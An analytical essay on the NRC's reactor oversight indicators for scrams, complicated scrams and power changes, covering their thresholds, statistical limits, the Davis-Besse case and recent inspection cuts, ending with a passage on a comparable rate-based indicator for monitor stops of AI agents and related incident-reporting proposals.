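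The indicator also left out some of the scrams that mattered most. The scrams that followed the August 2003 blackout went into the basic count, but NRC staff excluded them from this one because the guideline exempted losses of outside power. The exemption made little sense in an indicator meant to pick out severe scrams, because losing outside power is so dangerous.

In July 2007, after many FAQs and two notices to licensees, the NRC replaced the indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications," and the Nuclear Energy Institute revised its guideline the same month. The new count covers one year instead of three, so it is more current but flags different plants. If both indicators counted the same scrams, a reactor with one serious scram every year would turn White in its third year under the old indicator but never under the new one, while a reactor with two in six months would turn White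 only under the new one. The NRC expected the number of plants receiving extra oversight to stay about the same.

### Six conditions that make a scram complicated

Plant staff answer six questions in a flowchart after each unplanned scram, and a single "yes" means the scram counts as complicated. The questions differ by reactor type. The table follows Revision 7 of the Nuclear Energy Institute guideline. A bus is a set of conductors that distributes electricity to equipment.

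| Subject | Pressurized water reactor | Boiling water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods | Two or more rods fail to go in fully | The rods fail to reach, or instruments fail to confirm, a pattern that would keep the reactor shut down even when cold |
| Turbine or pressure | The turbine fails to trip, automatically or from a single switch | After the first disturbance, operators cannot control pressure without the safety relief valves |
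| Emergency power | A bus that feeds safety equipment stays without power for more than ten minutes | Same |
| Emergency injection | The plant generates a safety injection signal | The plant generates a signal for low-pressure injection |
| Main feedwater | Main feedwater stops and operators could not restore it under existing procedures | Same |
| Emergency procedures | Operators cannot finish the scram procedure without entering another emergency procedure | Pressure or water level still calls for emergency procedures after the first disturbance |

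The questions that determine whether a scram was complicated cover the period from the scram until the plant is stable, with pressure, temperature and water levels back within set ranges. They mostly concern how much extra work the operators had to do. One stuck control rod in a pressurized water reactor doesn't make a scram complicated, because the reactor is designed to allow for one. If the turbine doesn't trip automatically, an operator can trip it with one switch without the scram counting as complicated, but it does count if someone has to close valves individually.

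In the hypothetical pump failure in May, the scram's classification depends on whether operators could have used main feedwater. If the plant has a second working main feedwater pump that they could have running within about 30 minutes of needing it, the scram is uncomplicated, even if they leave the pump off and use the standby system throughout. If no main pump could run without a repair, the scram is complicated. Operators therefore gain nothing by restarting main feedwater just to improve the count, which makes the new definition clearly better than the old one in this respect.

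Disputes over which scrams count as complicated have continued. In 2009, the working group of NRC and industry representatives decided that a scram at Brunswick in North Carolina on 26 November 2008 was not complicated, after considering whether feedwater had been available. In 2010, it decided that a scram at Wolf Creek in Kansas was complicated. In its Brunswick decision, the group called for clearer general guidance, and revised wording on feedwater took effect in October 2011. In slides for NRC staff in September 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute listed the conditions for having feedwater available among the points that Revision 8 would clarify again.

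### Why the indicator stops at White

The indicator turns White when a reactor has more than one complicated scram in four quarters. Unlike the basic scram rate, this count is not adjusted for critical hours. A reactor that ran for half the year therefore has the same allowance as one that ran all year, even though it had about half as much time to scram.

The NRC set no Yellow or Red threshold because it could not tie the count directly to risk. This is probably unavoidable with the six conditions, because a turbine that needs two switches to trip and a total loss of feedwater each add one to the count but raise the chance of core damage by very different amounts. The indicator separates complicated scrams from routine ones but does not rank the complicated ones by risk.

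NRC staff tested the definition before adopting it, using events that the agency already considered serious. One set, from 2003 to mid-2004, came from the accident sequence precursor programme, in which NRC analysts use risk criteria to identify events and equipment faults that could have been steps towards an accident. The other consisted of scrams from 2005 to mid-2006 that had prompted special NRC inspections. In both sets, every scram that the staff had enough information to judge met the definition of complicated.

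That is good evidence that the definition rarely misses a serious scram, though the periods were short and the NRC does not give the number of events. The test could not measure false alarms because it included no ordinary scrams. For false alarms, the staff had industry data on scrams from 1995 to 2000. On that data, the indicator would have put about 5 percent of the industry in White, about the share they had aimed for with the basic rate.

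### Upsets that stop short of a scram

The other companion indicator counts unplanned changes in reactor power of more than 20 percent of full power, excluding scrams. Like the basic rate, it is calculated per 7,000 critical hours, with a minimum of 2,400. A rate above 6 is White, which a reactor with 8,000 critical hours reaches on its seventh power change.

An unplanned power change is not dangerous in itself, but the Nuclear Energy Institute says it could have challenged safety functions under other plant conditions. The faults behind it, such as unreliable pumps and poor maintenance, may later cause a scram, so the NRC treats the indicator as an early warning for the other indicators. Because the link to risk is indirect, NRC staff did not set a Yellow or Red threshold.

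If one fault causes a power reduction and then a scram, the company reports only the scram, but it reports both if their causes differ. In a 2001 case in NRC records, operators reduced power because of a leak in the generator's cooling water. When they took the turbine off line, air rushed in through a badly tightened access cover, the condenser lost its vacuum, and the operators had to scram the reactor. The plant had to report one event under each indicator.

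#### The 72-hour rule

Plants also change power on purpose for tests, for repairs and to suit the grid, so the guideline uses elapsed time to separate planned reductions from unplanned ones. A reduction counts as unplanned if operators start it less than 72 hours after someone discovers an abnormal condition, and as planned if they start it later, regardless of how much planning took place in between.

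The 72 hours represent the typical time needed to assess a problem, prepare the work orders and complete the safety reviews. This is a reasonable dividing line between orderly work and reaction, and the company has to keep records of when the problem was found and when power was changed. But a company that could be ready in two days has a reason to wait until the 72 hours have passed. Suppose plant staff find a deteriorating pump seal on Friday morning. Saturday night would be a good time to reduce power and replace it, since demand for electricity is low, but the reduction would count as unplanned. If the company waits until the following Saturday, the reduction doesn't count, but the plant runs for another week with a bad seal.

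The guideline limits how far a company can take this. A company monitoring a slowly worsening fault must have a plan to reduce power when the fault reaches a set limit. If the fault suddenly gets worse and forces a quick response, the reduction counts no matter how long ago staff discovered the fault. A company that waits therefore risks a counted reduction, though the odds are often in its favour.

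At a June 2000 meeting, whose papers Spector collected, the NRC worried that plants would keep running with a fault until the 72 hours had passed. It asked the industry to consider counting every power change above 20 percent, whatever the reason, and raising the threshold to compensate. That would have removed any benefit from waiting.

The industry task force collected data from about half the industry for 1996 to 1998 and argued against the idea. Pressurized water reactors averaged about 12 such changes over the three years, and boiling water reactors about 28. More than a third of the changes at boiling water reactors were control rod adjustments, which ranged in number from 1 to 26 depending on the design. Turbine valve tests accounted for a quarter of the changes at pressurized water reactors, but only a third of the units had to do these tests at reduced power. A single threshold for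 all plants would have reflected differences in design more than in performance, and a list of exceptions would have made the rule complicated again.

That was a strong objection to the NRC's alternative, but the task force's defence of the existing rule was weaker. It wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of plants managing the indicator, but the process had covered the whole industry for only about ten weeks. The task force itself worried that companies might put off preventive maintenance to avoid a count.

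Company records would allow a better test. The NRC could collect the time between discovery and power reduction for several hundred faults and look for a cluster just after 72 hours. A cluster would not be conclusive, because three days is also supposed to be the normal preparation time. But if plants with few counted changes reduced power after two days, and plants close to the threshold waited just over three for similar repairs, it would be hard to explain the difference except as an effort to avoid the count.

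#### Hatch: when does a power change end?

The 20 percent limit can be as awkward to apply as the 72-hour limit. On 9 October 2025, workers at Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia were bypassing the logic that automatically slows the reactor's recirculation pumps. The pumps slowed anyway, and power fell from 99.9 to 80.3 percent, a drop of 19.6 points, which was just too small to count. Operators confirmed that the plant was stable and set a target band of about 78 to 82 percent. Over roughly the next one and a half to three hours, power drifted down to 78.0 percent, a total drop of 21.9 points.

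The drift came from xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Xenon builds up for several hours after a reactor's power falls and pushes the power down further. The senior resident inspector considered the drift part of the original power change, which would make the event count. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, disagreed and submitted NRC's *FAQ 26-01* (2026) in April. Southern Nuclear argued that the upset had ended once the plant was stable, and that the later decline was predictable physics and involved no new fault or operator error. It added that operators should not have to take less cautious actions just to keep power above an arbitrary threshold.

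The inspector's reading fits the definition better, because the definition covers changes that an abnormal condition "required or resulted in". The runback caused the xenon to build up, and the drift is easier to attribute to the runback because operators could predict it. The operators also chose a band whose lower end was more than 20 points below the starting power. Under Southern Nuclear's proposal, the result would depend on when a company declared its plant stable, which is harder for an outsider to check than a power reading.

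Southern Nuclear's point about incentives is still fair. If the drift counts, an operator whose reactor has settled at 80.3 percent power has a reason to withdraw control rods or speed up the pumps to hold it there. But one event is a weak reason when it takes seven to reach White, and any fixed limit will produce a few cases like this, in which the underlying upset is the same size whether or not the plant reports it.

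### The proposal to abolish the complicated-scram indicator

By September 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute and NRC staff were discussing whether to eliminate the complicated-scram indicator. The following April, Riti (2026) made the institute's formal case in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, arguing that the indicator gives the NRC no new information. Every complicated scram is already in the basic count, and the NRC inspects each one and assesses any findings. Riti also argued that the threshold has no basis in risk, that the indicator gives no early warning, and that it takes too much of everyone's time. Four of the eight FAQs submitted since 2022 concerned this indicator.

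The complicated-scram indicator is not redundant in one important case. Suppose a reactor has two scrams in 8,000 critical hours, and main feedwater fails beyond recovery in both. The basic rate is 1.8, well inside Green. The complicated-scram indicator turns White, which triggers a supplemental inspection, and the company has to explain both events to inspectors and look for a shared cause. Without the indicator, only another indicator or an inspection finding could trigger that inspection. Inspectors would still have looked at each scram, but usually one at a time.

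The argument about risk would also apply to the White thresholds for the basic scram rate and power changes, which NRC staff likewise based on industry performance. Riti cites the NRC's admission that it could not link the complicated-scram count to core damage frequency but leaves out the tests against precursor events and special inspections. Those tests are the main evidence that the count picks out scrams that matter for safety.

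The figure for FAQs is accurate. NRC's archive has questions about complicated scrams at Diablo Canyon, Susquehanna and Peach Bottom, and NRC's *ROP Task Force Approved FAQ Log* (2025) adds one about Waterford. But these four questions amount to about one a year across more than 90 reactors. Two of the other four questions concerned the basic scram count, which nobody proposes to abolish. Some of the work behind disputes never reaches an FAQ, so the burden is larger than four questions, but Riti does not estimate the hours involved.

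Riti is right that the indicator is not an early warning, since a plant has already had two complicated scrams by the time the indicator turns White. The basic scram count has the same limitation. Riti also cites the ADVANCE Act and the executive order of May 2025, but they support removing the indicator only if it is redundant.

A list of the reactors that turned White on complicated scrams alone would settle whether to keep the indicator. The NRC should keep it if the supplemental inspections at those plants found common causes that nobody had noticed, but could drop it with little loss if they found nothing that the routine follow-up had missed. Riti offers no such list. Until someone compiles one, the case for keeping the indicator is stronger, particularly because the NRC has just cut the baseline inspections that would have to replace it.

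#### Reactors that do not fit the questions

Riti's most persuasive complaint is that plant design affects how easily operators can restart the main feedwater pumps after a scram, since some plants drive them with steam and others with electric motors. The guideline already lets plants whose design or procedures prevent a restart answer "no" to the feedwater question if the system is undamaged and available.

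The AP1000, a newer design used at Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, is harder to accommodate. Its passive safety systems cool the reactor by means such as gravity and natural circulation instead of large pumps, and it has an additional source of feedwater outside those systems. A loss of main feedwater is therefore a weaker sign of danger at Vogtle 3 than at an older plant. In November 2020, the NRC approved a white paper on adapting the criteria, and NRC's *FAQ 21-01* (2021) was meant to put those changes into the guideline. Southern Nuclear proposed further changes in September 2025, as Benney recorded.

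These differences are a good reason to rewrite the questions for the AP1000, but not to stop asking them at the older reactors that make up nearly all of the industry.

#### The safety-system index and the pending decisions

At the April 2026 meeting, the Nuclear Energy Institute also proposed eliminating the risk-based index for safety equipment that the NRC introduced in 2006. Riti objects that the complicated-scram count lacks a basis in risk, but the equipment index has the most direct basis in risk of any indicator in the programme, so the institute needs a different argument against it. If the NRC accepted both proposals, the Mitigating Systems cornerstone would have one indicator left, a count of failures that prevented or could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. No indicator would then distinguish a scram with working backup equipment from one without.

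Both papers were meant to support a general review of the indicators, but NRC staff had dropped that plan by the time the papers arrived. King told the Commission in February that the staff would instead review indicators case by case, beginning in January 2026. The staff and the institute had already agreed to start with complicated scrams and the equipment index. A case-by-case review makes it easier to examine the evidence for each indicator, but the staff could approve two removals separately without considering their combined effect.

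At the April meeting, according to Benney, the NRC only acknowledged receiving the papers. NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026), dated the same day, lists both papers and the Hatch question as under review. The AP1000 proposal was on hold until the staff decided whether to keep the complicated-scram indicator.

NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) lists the status of the Hatch question and the white papers on the agenda for the 23 July meeting but records no decision. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Public Meeting* (2026) gives the agenda for the next meeting, on 24 September, only as "TBD".

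## How well the scram count identifies poorly performing plants

The NRC sends extra inspectors to a plant with a White scram rate because it takes frequent scrams as a possible sign of poor maintenance, operation or management. Before the oversight process began, NRC staff tested the indicators by comparing them with the agency's earlier opinions of particular plants.

### The test on 17 reactors

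The Nuclear Energy Institute first tested a draft set of indicators on eight plants that it considered excellent, average or declining and eight from the NRC's watch list. The scram data covered 1990 to 1997. The institute concluded that the indicators could distinguish good plants from bad ones, but most of the evidence came from power changes and safety system failures, not from scrams.

NRC staff then ran their own test on 17 reactors that the agency's senior managers had already rated.

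| Managers' rating | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Superior | Both Vogtle units, Callaway |
| Average | Three Mile Island 1, Davis-Besse, both Point Beach units |
| Trending (declining) | Hope Creek, both D.C. Cook units, Cooper |
| Watch list | All three Millstone units, Maine Yankee, Crystal River, Indian Point 3 |

According to the NRC's technical basis document, the indicators as a set could generally separate the superior plants from the poor ones but were less effective for plants in the middle. Power changes and safety system failures again matched the managers' opinions most closely. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems or other weaknesses that no indicator covered, and the staff expected inspectors to keep finding those.

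The sample was small, with 17 reactors on only 12 sites, and the superior group came from two of those sites. Reactors on one site usually share managers and procedures, so Millstone's three units were not fully independent tests.

The test was also partly circular. The managers' ratings came from the system that the new process was meant to replace because it was subjective and inconsistent. If the indicators had matched the ratings perfectly, they would have reproduced the old system's mistakes. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) traces the complaint of subjectivity back to 1982, when social scientists hired by the NRC noticed it in how the agency's staff assessed plants.

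The managers had probably also seen some of the same data. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020) reports that the NRC's earlier indicator programme counted automatic scrams and safety system failures, and that its results fed into decisions about individual plants. Some agreement between the managers' ratings and both indicators was therefore likely. The result for scrams looks worse in this light, because they still matched the ratings less closely than safety system failures did.

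The ratings also did poorly at predicting performance over the following decade. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), lists how long each of the weaker reactors spent above the normal level of oversight in the process's first ten years. Callaway, one of the three superior reactors, spent 45 percent of that time above the normal level. Millstone 3, from the watch list, was one of only ten reactors that never left normal oversight. The plants may have changed, or the managers may have misjudged them. Either way, an indicator's agreement with ratings from the late 1990s does not show that it can predict which plants will have trouble.

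NRC staff also asked whether the indicators got worse before accident precursors occurred. This is a more useful question because precursors depend much less on managers' opinions of a plant. The summary in the technical basis document does not include the answer.

### How much is chance

Even a perfect link between scrams and poor management would be hard to see in one year of data, because scrams are so rare. A simple way to estimate the effect of chance is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. At 8,000 critical hours, roughly a normal year of operation, a reactor needs four scrams to turn White. If its long-run average is λ scrams a year, the probability of four or more is

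$$P(\text{White}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda^3}{6}\right)$$

The terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one, two and three scrams. For a reactor that averages two scrams a year, the bracket is 6.33 and e⁻² is 0.135, so their product is 0.857, which leaves a 14 percent chance of White. The table gives the results for other averages, with the chance of reaching three scrams for comparison.

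| Long-run average scrams a year | Chance of three or more | Chance of four or more (White) | Chance of seven or more (Yellow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% | Almost nil |
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 32% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% | 11% |

False alarms are rare at a good plant. A reactor that averages one scram every two years has about a 1 in 570 chance of turning White in a given year. Such a false alarm wrongly suggests that the reactor has a high underlying scram rate, but the four scrams that triggered it are real, and inspectors may learn something from them.

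The bigger problem is that the scram count misses poorly performing plants, so a Green scram rate is weak evidence that a plant is good. A reactor that averages two scrams a year scrams four times as often as one that averages 0.5, but it will stay Green in six years out of seven. Over five separate years, it has a 46 percent chance of never turning White. A reactor that averages four scrams a year, which is above the threshold, still has a 43 percent chance of staying Green in one year and a 19 percent chance of doing so two years in a row.

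A White rate is stronger evidence that a reactor is weak when ordinary reactors scram less often. Suppose that 90 reactors are ordinary and five are weak, with the weak ones averaging two scrams a year. If the ordinary reactors average one scram a year, about 1.7 of them will turn White each year by chance, along with 0.7 of the weak ones, so most White reactors will be ordinary. If the ordinary reactors average 0.5, only about 0.2 of them will turn White each year, and roughly four in five White reactors will be weak. In both cases the threshold catches only 0.7 weak reactors a year on average and misses more than four of the five.

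The model somewhat understates the probability that a reactor turns White during a calendar year, because the NRC recalculates the rate every quarter, giving the reactor several overlapping chances to do so. The model also assumes that scrams are independent, but they sometimes share a cause. At Grand Gulf in 2020, one badly managed turbine project led to five scrams. Such clustering makes both quiet years and very bad years more common than the model predicts. This helps the indicator somewhat, because the NRC most wants to find runs of scrams with a shared cause.

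Because scram counts are small, companies can also easily dismiss a bad result as chance. When the indicators and inspection findings at Palo Verde in Arizona began to get worse, the owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies, according to UCS. The figures above show that this explanation is usually plausible for a single White result. But extra inspections then found several more problems, and the owner replaced the plant's senior managers as the reactors moved into higher columns of the Action Matrix. UCS considers this an example of the oversight process at its best. The case suggests that crossing the threshold is better treated as a reason to inspect a plant than as proof that it is performing poorly. Even so, all three reactors spent more than four years of the decade outside normal oversight.

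### What has happened since 2000

King compiled industry-wide trends from 2000 to 2024 to support the recent cut in inspections. All of them show improvement, but the amount varies a lot.

| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams per year | 2000–2004 with 2020 onwards | Down by about half |
| Accident precursors per year | Over the 25 years | Down about 60% |
| Green findings that revealed themselves through a fault | Over about 20 years | Down 25–50% |
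| White, Yellow and Red findings per year | 2000–2014 with 2015–2024 | Down about 70% |
| White, Yellow and Red indicators per year | 2000–2014 with 2015–2024 | Down 86% |

Scrams rose slightly at the end of the period. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted over the 25 years, but King's staff got essentially the same results when they calculated the figures per reactor.

The 86 percent fall partly reflects how thresholds work, although it looks like the strongest evidence of improvement. If a reactor's average falls from one scram a year to 0.5, its chance of having four or more in a year falls from 1.9 to 0.18 percent, a drop of about 90 percent. Halving the number of scrams can therefore remove nearly all the White results. King's figure covers all the indicators, so the comparison is only rough, but an 86 percent fall is compatible with plants having about half as many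 problems as before.

Three explanations are plausible: the plants are safer, the thresholds have become too easy, or companies are managing the numbers.

#### Safer plants

Scrams fell from 285 in 1988 to 92 in 2000, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's data, and to 44 in 2018. More than half of the decline came before the current thresholds existed, so the oversight process cannot have caused most of it.

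Companies also have a strong commercial reason to avoid scrams, because a reactor that trips stops earning money. The institute attributes part of the decline to work on single-point vulnerabilities, which are components whose failure alone can trip a reactor. Replacing these components improves safety by making upsets less likely, but a plant can also lower its scram rate this way without improving the rest of its maintenance.

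Precursors are the best evidence of a wider improvement. King says the criteria for identifying them have stayed fairly consistent since 2000. Precursors overlap with scrams, since a reactor trip combined with other failures can be a precursor, but they also include faulty equipment that never caused a trip.

Some of the other evidence is not fully independent of the scram count. The institute reports that NRC risk models put the risk of core damage at a range of representative plants three to seven times lower than before. Those models use the frequency of upsets as an input, so the fall in scrams accounts for part of the reduction. King attributes much of the fall in White, Yellow and Red findings to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less risky, and some of it to changed thresholds for security findings. The modifications may well have made the plants safer, but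 the fall in findings does not establish that companies make fewer mistakes.

#### Thresholds that no longer separate plants

At the end of 2019, every indicator at every US plant was Green, and so was every inspection finding that had a colour. The institute presented this as a sign of success, and it may have been. But inspectors cannot use the colours to decide which plant to visit when every plant has the same one.

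Congress's auditors at GAO had raised the same concern when the process was six years old. Their *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) found that 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005, or about 0.5 percent, were outside Green. None was Yellow or Red, and four of the 15 indicators examined had never left Green. GAO compared this with the 5 percent of plants that the designers had expected to exceed each threshold. Industry officials replied that the high number of Green results reflected good performance.

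GAO's comparison exaggerates the shortfall because it used the share of quarterly reports outside Green, whereas the designers' 5 percent referred to plants that would exceed a threshold at some point. GAO found that 46 of the 103 plants had never had an indicator outside Green, so 57, or 55 percent, had. If 5 percent of plants had exceeded the threshold for each of the 15 indicators, independently of the others, the expected figure would be 54 percent. About as many plants were therefore exceeding the thresholds as the designers had intended, although over a somewhat longer period than the three years of scram data the designers had used.

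That was twenty years ago, and the industry average has since fallen from about 0.9 scrams per reactor a year to about half that. A plant that averages four scrams a year is still as likely to cross the White threshold as it was then. A plant that averages two has gone from about twice the industry average to about four times it, but its chance of turning White is still only 14 percent.

If the third scram turned a reactor White, a weak reactor's chance of being flagged would rise to 32 percent. A typical reactor today would have a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm, less than the 1.9 percent chance that a reactor averaging one scram a year has under the present rule. In the example of 90 ordinary and five weak reactors, inspectors would visit about 1.3 ordinary and 1.6 weak ones each year. The NRC could therefore tighten the threshold and keep false alarms near their level in 2000. This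 is a better reason to change the threshold than the fact that nearly every plant is Green.

#### Managing the numbers

Several plant managers told GAO that they watch the indicators closely, "manage to" the thresholds, and often act well before reaching one. The NRC hoped for responses such as repairing an unreliable pump after the second scram. But managers could also improve the indicator without improving the plant, by disputing classifications or putting off a repair.

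Public interest groups suspected early on that the second kind was common. In the NRC's survey for 2002, they said that companies worked to keep every indicator Green, and that the indicators had become ineffective at finding significant problems and gave a false sense of security. Industry respondents were generally positive. The NRC acknowledged that the criticism was enough for the programme to miss its target for minimising unintended effects on safety. The staff responded with a plan to improve the indicators for leaks from the reactor's cooling system. The plan addressed a gap in what the indicators measured, but not the incentive to keep them Green.

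Manipulation probably explains little of the decline in scrams. Scrams were falling steeply before any threshold carried a penalty, and a reactor trip is hard to hide. Precursors fell by a similar proportion, which would be surprising if companies had improved only their reporting. The old concern that operators might hold back from manual scrams remains untested, but they would have had to hold back from a great many to explain a decline this large.

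Other indicators may be easier than the scram count to keep Green without fixing the underlying problem. GAO described a plant whose indicator for its public warning system had always been Green, although inspectors noted that the system did not always work properly.

The evidence suggests that plants have fewer upsets than in 2000 and that this has made the White threshold less useful for telling plants apart.

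### Davis-Besse

The indicators' most serious failure came in the second year of the process. On 6 March 2002, NRC (2002) announced that it had sent annual assessment letters to all 103 operating plants. The next day, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel head that seals the top of the reactor vessel.

The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. Tubes that pass through the vessel head had cracked, and the leaking acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup cooling systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the vessel head failed.

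According to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), Davis-Besse received only Green results, on both indicators and inspection findings, from the start of the oversight process in April 2000 until the corrosion was discovered. An NRC inspection team later concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so it was under way throughout that period.

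The scram count could hardly have revealed the corrosion before an accident, because corrosion does not trip a reactor until something breaks. Even after an accident, the indicator could have stayed Green, since one scram in a normal year gives a rate of 0.9.

Other measurements did contain warnings:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after the company repaired a faulty valve in 1999.
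- Staff cleaned boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, the coolers had seldom needed cleaning.
- Boric acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.

The leakage was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so the agency did not treat it as a significant safety concern. A comparison with the plant's own history would have shown that the leakage had at least doubled. This is a good reason to watch trends at individual plants, although trends are more useful for a leak that staff can measure continuously than for scrams that occur once a year.

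The new process may have made the warnings harder to see. NRC inspectors mentioned the leakage, boric acid and rust in their 1999 reports. From spring 2000, they could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, and their reports no longer mentioned these problems. An inspector elsewhere who might have recognised the pattern was then less likely to read about it.

#### A good reputation and fewer inspectors

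NRC staff considered Davis-Besse a good performer before 2000. The regional office was short of inspectors and sent those it had to plants with known problems. In 1999 Davis-Besse received significantly fewer inspection hours than other single-reactor plants in the region. UCS argues that this pattern reinforced itself, because few inspections produced few findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant was good and needed little attention. In March 2001 the NRC reported that the plant's programme for identifying and resolving problems was working properly. By August 2002 the agency was refusing to let the plant restart until the owner had corrected that programme.

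UCS suspects that a shortage of inspectors affects ratings more generally. The indicators are Green more than 99 percent of the time, so inspection findings largely determine which plants get extra oversight. The NRC controls the colour and timing of those findings. Over the first decade, each of the NRC's four regions averaged five or six reactors outside normal oversight. UCS thought this number might reflect how many problem plants a region could handle.

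The regional figures only weakly support that suspicion, since they amount to between 19 and 25 percent of the reactors in each region, about what one would expect if plants with problems were spread evenly around the country. UCS also cites unnamed NRC insiders who say that managers changed a finding's colour to suit the supply of inspectors. This would be serious if true, but UCS itself calls its evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. King, by contrast, argues that the NRC applies the thresholds for findings above Green more consistently because those findings get more review than Green ones. More review does help consistency, but it would not reveal a problem that managers had already downgraded to Green.

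#### The NRC's response

In their assessment for 2002, NRC staff still called the new process effective. They said that they had not anticipated how aggressive the corrosion could be, and that inspections before 2000 had not emphasised it either. That is a fair defence of the new process compared with the old one. But the agency's task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC acknowledges in a fact sheet that its assessment of Davis-Besse "did not consider all available information".

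GAO wanted the NRC to develop a method for spotting early signs of deteriorating safety. The NRC objected that this would involve it in managing the plants, and that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. GAO answered that it was asking the NRC to analyse data on how companies behaved, not to tell them how to run their plants. GAO had the better argument, because the NRC already used scram counts in this way without managing the plants' maintenance.

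A reliable early sign of poor performance is harder to find. In its 2006 review, GAO found that all five plants that had reached the highest level of oversight had a recognised pattern of human error or poor problem-solving, either beforehand or at the time. But 13 to 30 plants a year had such a pattern, and most never came close to that level of oversight, so using the pattern as a warning sign would have produced many more false alarms than the scram count does.

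The NRC generally agreed with the 2006 review. Its officials told GAO that they were looking broadly at how to make the indicators more useful, partly because the indicators had been less effective than expected at identifying poorly performing plants early. Nearly twenty years later, the agency planned another broad revision but later dropped it.

### Using the trends to justify fewer inspections

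King used the fall in scrams, precursors and results outside Green to argue for cutting baseline inspection by 38 percent, and Weaver cited the same trends in voting for the proposal. The trends are good evidence that the industry has improved, but much weaker evidence of how many inspections it now needs.

King acknowledged that the trend in precursors does not measure the performance of any particular plant. The baseline programme is largely meant to find the plant that differs from the rest, and the average can fall while one reactor gets steadily worse. The NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention because it thought the plant was good. The 2026 cut applies similar reasoning to the whole industry, although every site keeps its resident inspectors.

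The trends also mainly measure upsets, while some of the largest cuts are to inspections that look for hidden faults. Weaver wrote that engineering inspections matter because they "proactively identify latent design and program vulnerabilities", yet supported moving them to a three-year cycle after two years. A latent fault in a backup system can last for years without causing a scram. A low scram count is therefore a reasonable argument for fewer checks on the equipment that causes scrams, but it is weak evidence about the equipment that is supposed to work afterwards.

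After Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force called for specific guidance on inspecting how companies control boric acid corrosion. King's staff proposed reducing the hours for the boric acid review, citing survey data and industry performance. The reduction may be sensible, because many plants have installed new vessel heads since Davis-Besse, made with alloys that resist cracking. Those replacements are a much better reason for it than the general trend in scrams, and the NRC could have justified more of its cuts in the same way.

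Longstreth and colleagues, writing mainly about licensing, warn that the wider reform of the NRC could go too far and damage public confidence in nuclear safety. For inspections, the main safeguard is that the NRC can reverse the cuts if performance declines.

Scram counts would be a slow way to detect a decline. With about 45 scrams a year across the industry, chance alone will usually produce anything from 32 to 58. If the true rate rose by 20 percent, the expected number would be 54, which is within that range. Even over two years, the increase would be about 18 scrams on a base of 90, still just within the normal range. The NRC would probably notice a doubling within a year.

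## Designing a comparable indicator for AI safeguards

AI agents could give a regulator far more data than reactor scrams do. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or filling in forms, with little direction along the way. Companies already use monitors that stop agents partway through a task. A regulator could count those stops, divide them by the agents' running time and compare the rate with a threshold.

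### What others have proposed

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this scheme. The closest, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten incidents. For harms with no clear beginning or end, such as the effect of chatbots on users with mental health problems, it proposes "tolerance-based monitoring", in which an abnormal change in the rate triggers a response, much as banks act when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. It would also assess incidents with a shared root cause together and give near misses their own criterion. But its rates would measure harm already happening, whereas a scram count measures how often a safeguard had to act.

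*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. Ortega cites the NRC rule that makes any manual or automatic actuation of the reactor protection system reportable, and wants AI companies to report precursors to harm too. Before releasing a model, a company would write a structured argument that it poses no threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the company would have to report within 24 hours. The scheme centres on individual events, so it resembles the NRC's event reports more than its indicators.

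Others want regulators to learn from near misses without turning them into a rate. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats near misses as evidence about the health of a whole deployment. The governance index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes explicit coverage of near misses in its scoring. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI framework that required companies to report near misses.

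Engineers already have suitable rates. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a formula that divides the total human interventions in a set of tasks by the total steps the agents took. Like the scram rate, the result is a count per unit of exposure, but developers use it to evaluate agents, and no regulator has set a threshold for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) reports that air traffic regulators track incidents per flight operation, which is closer to the NRC's practice.

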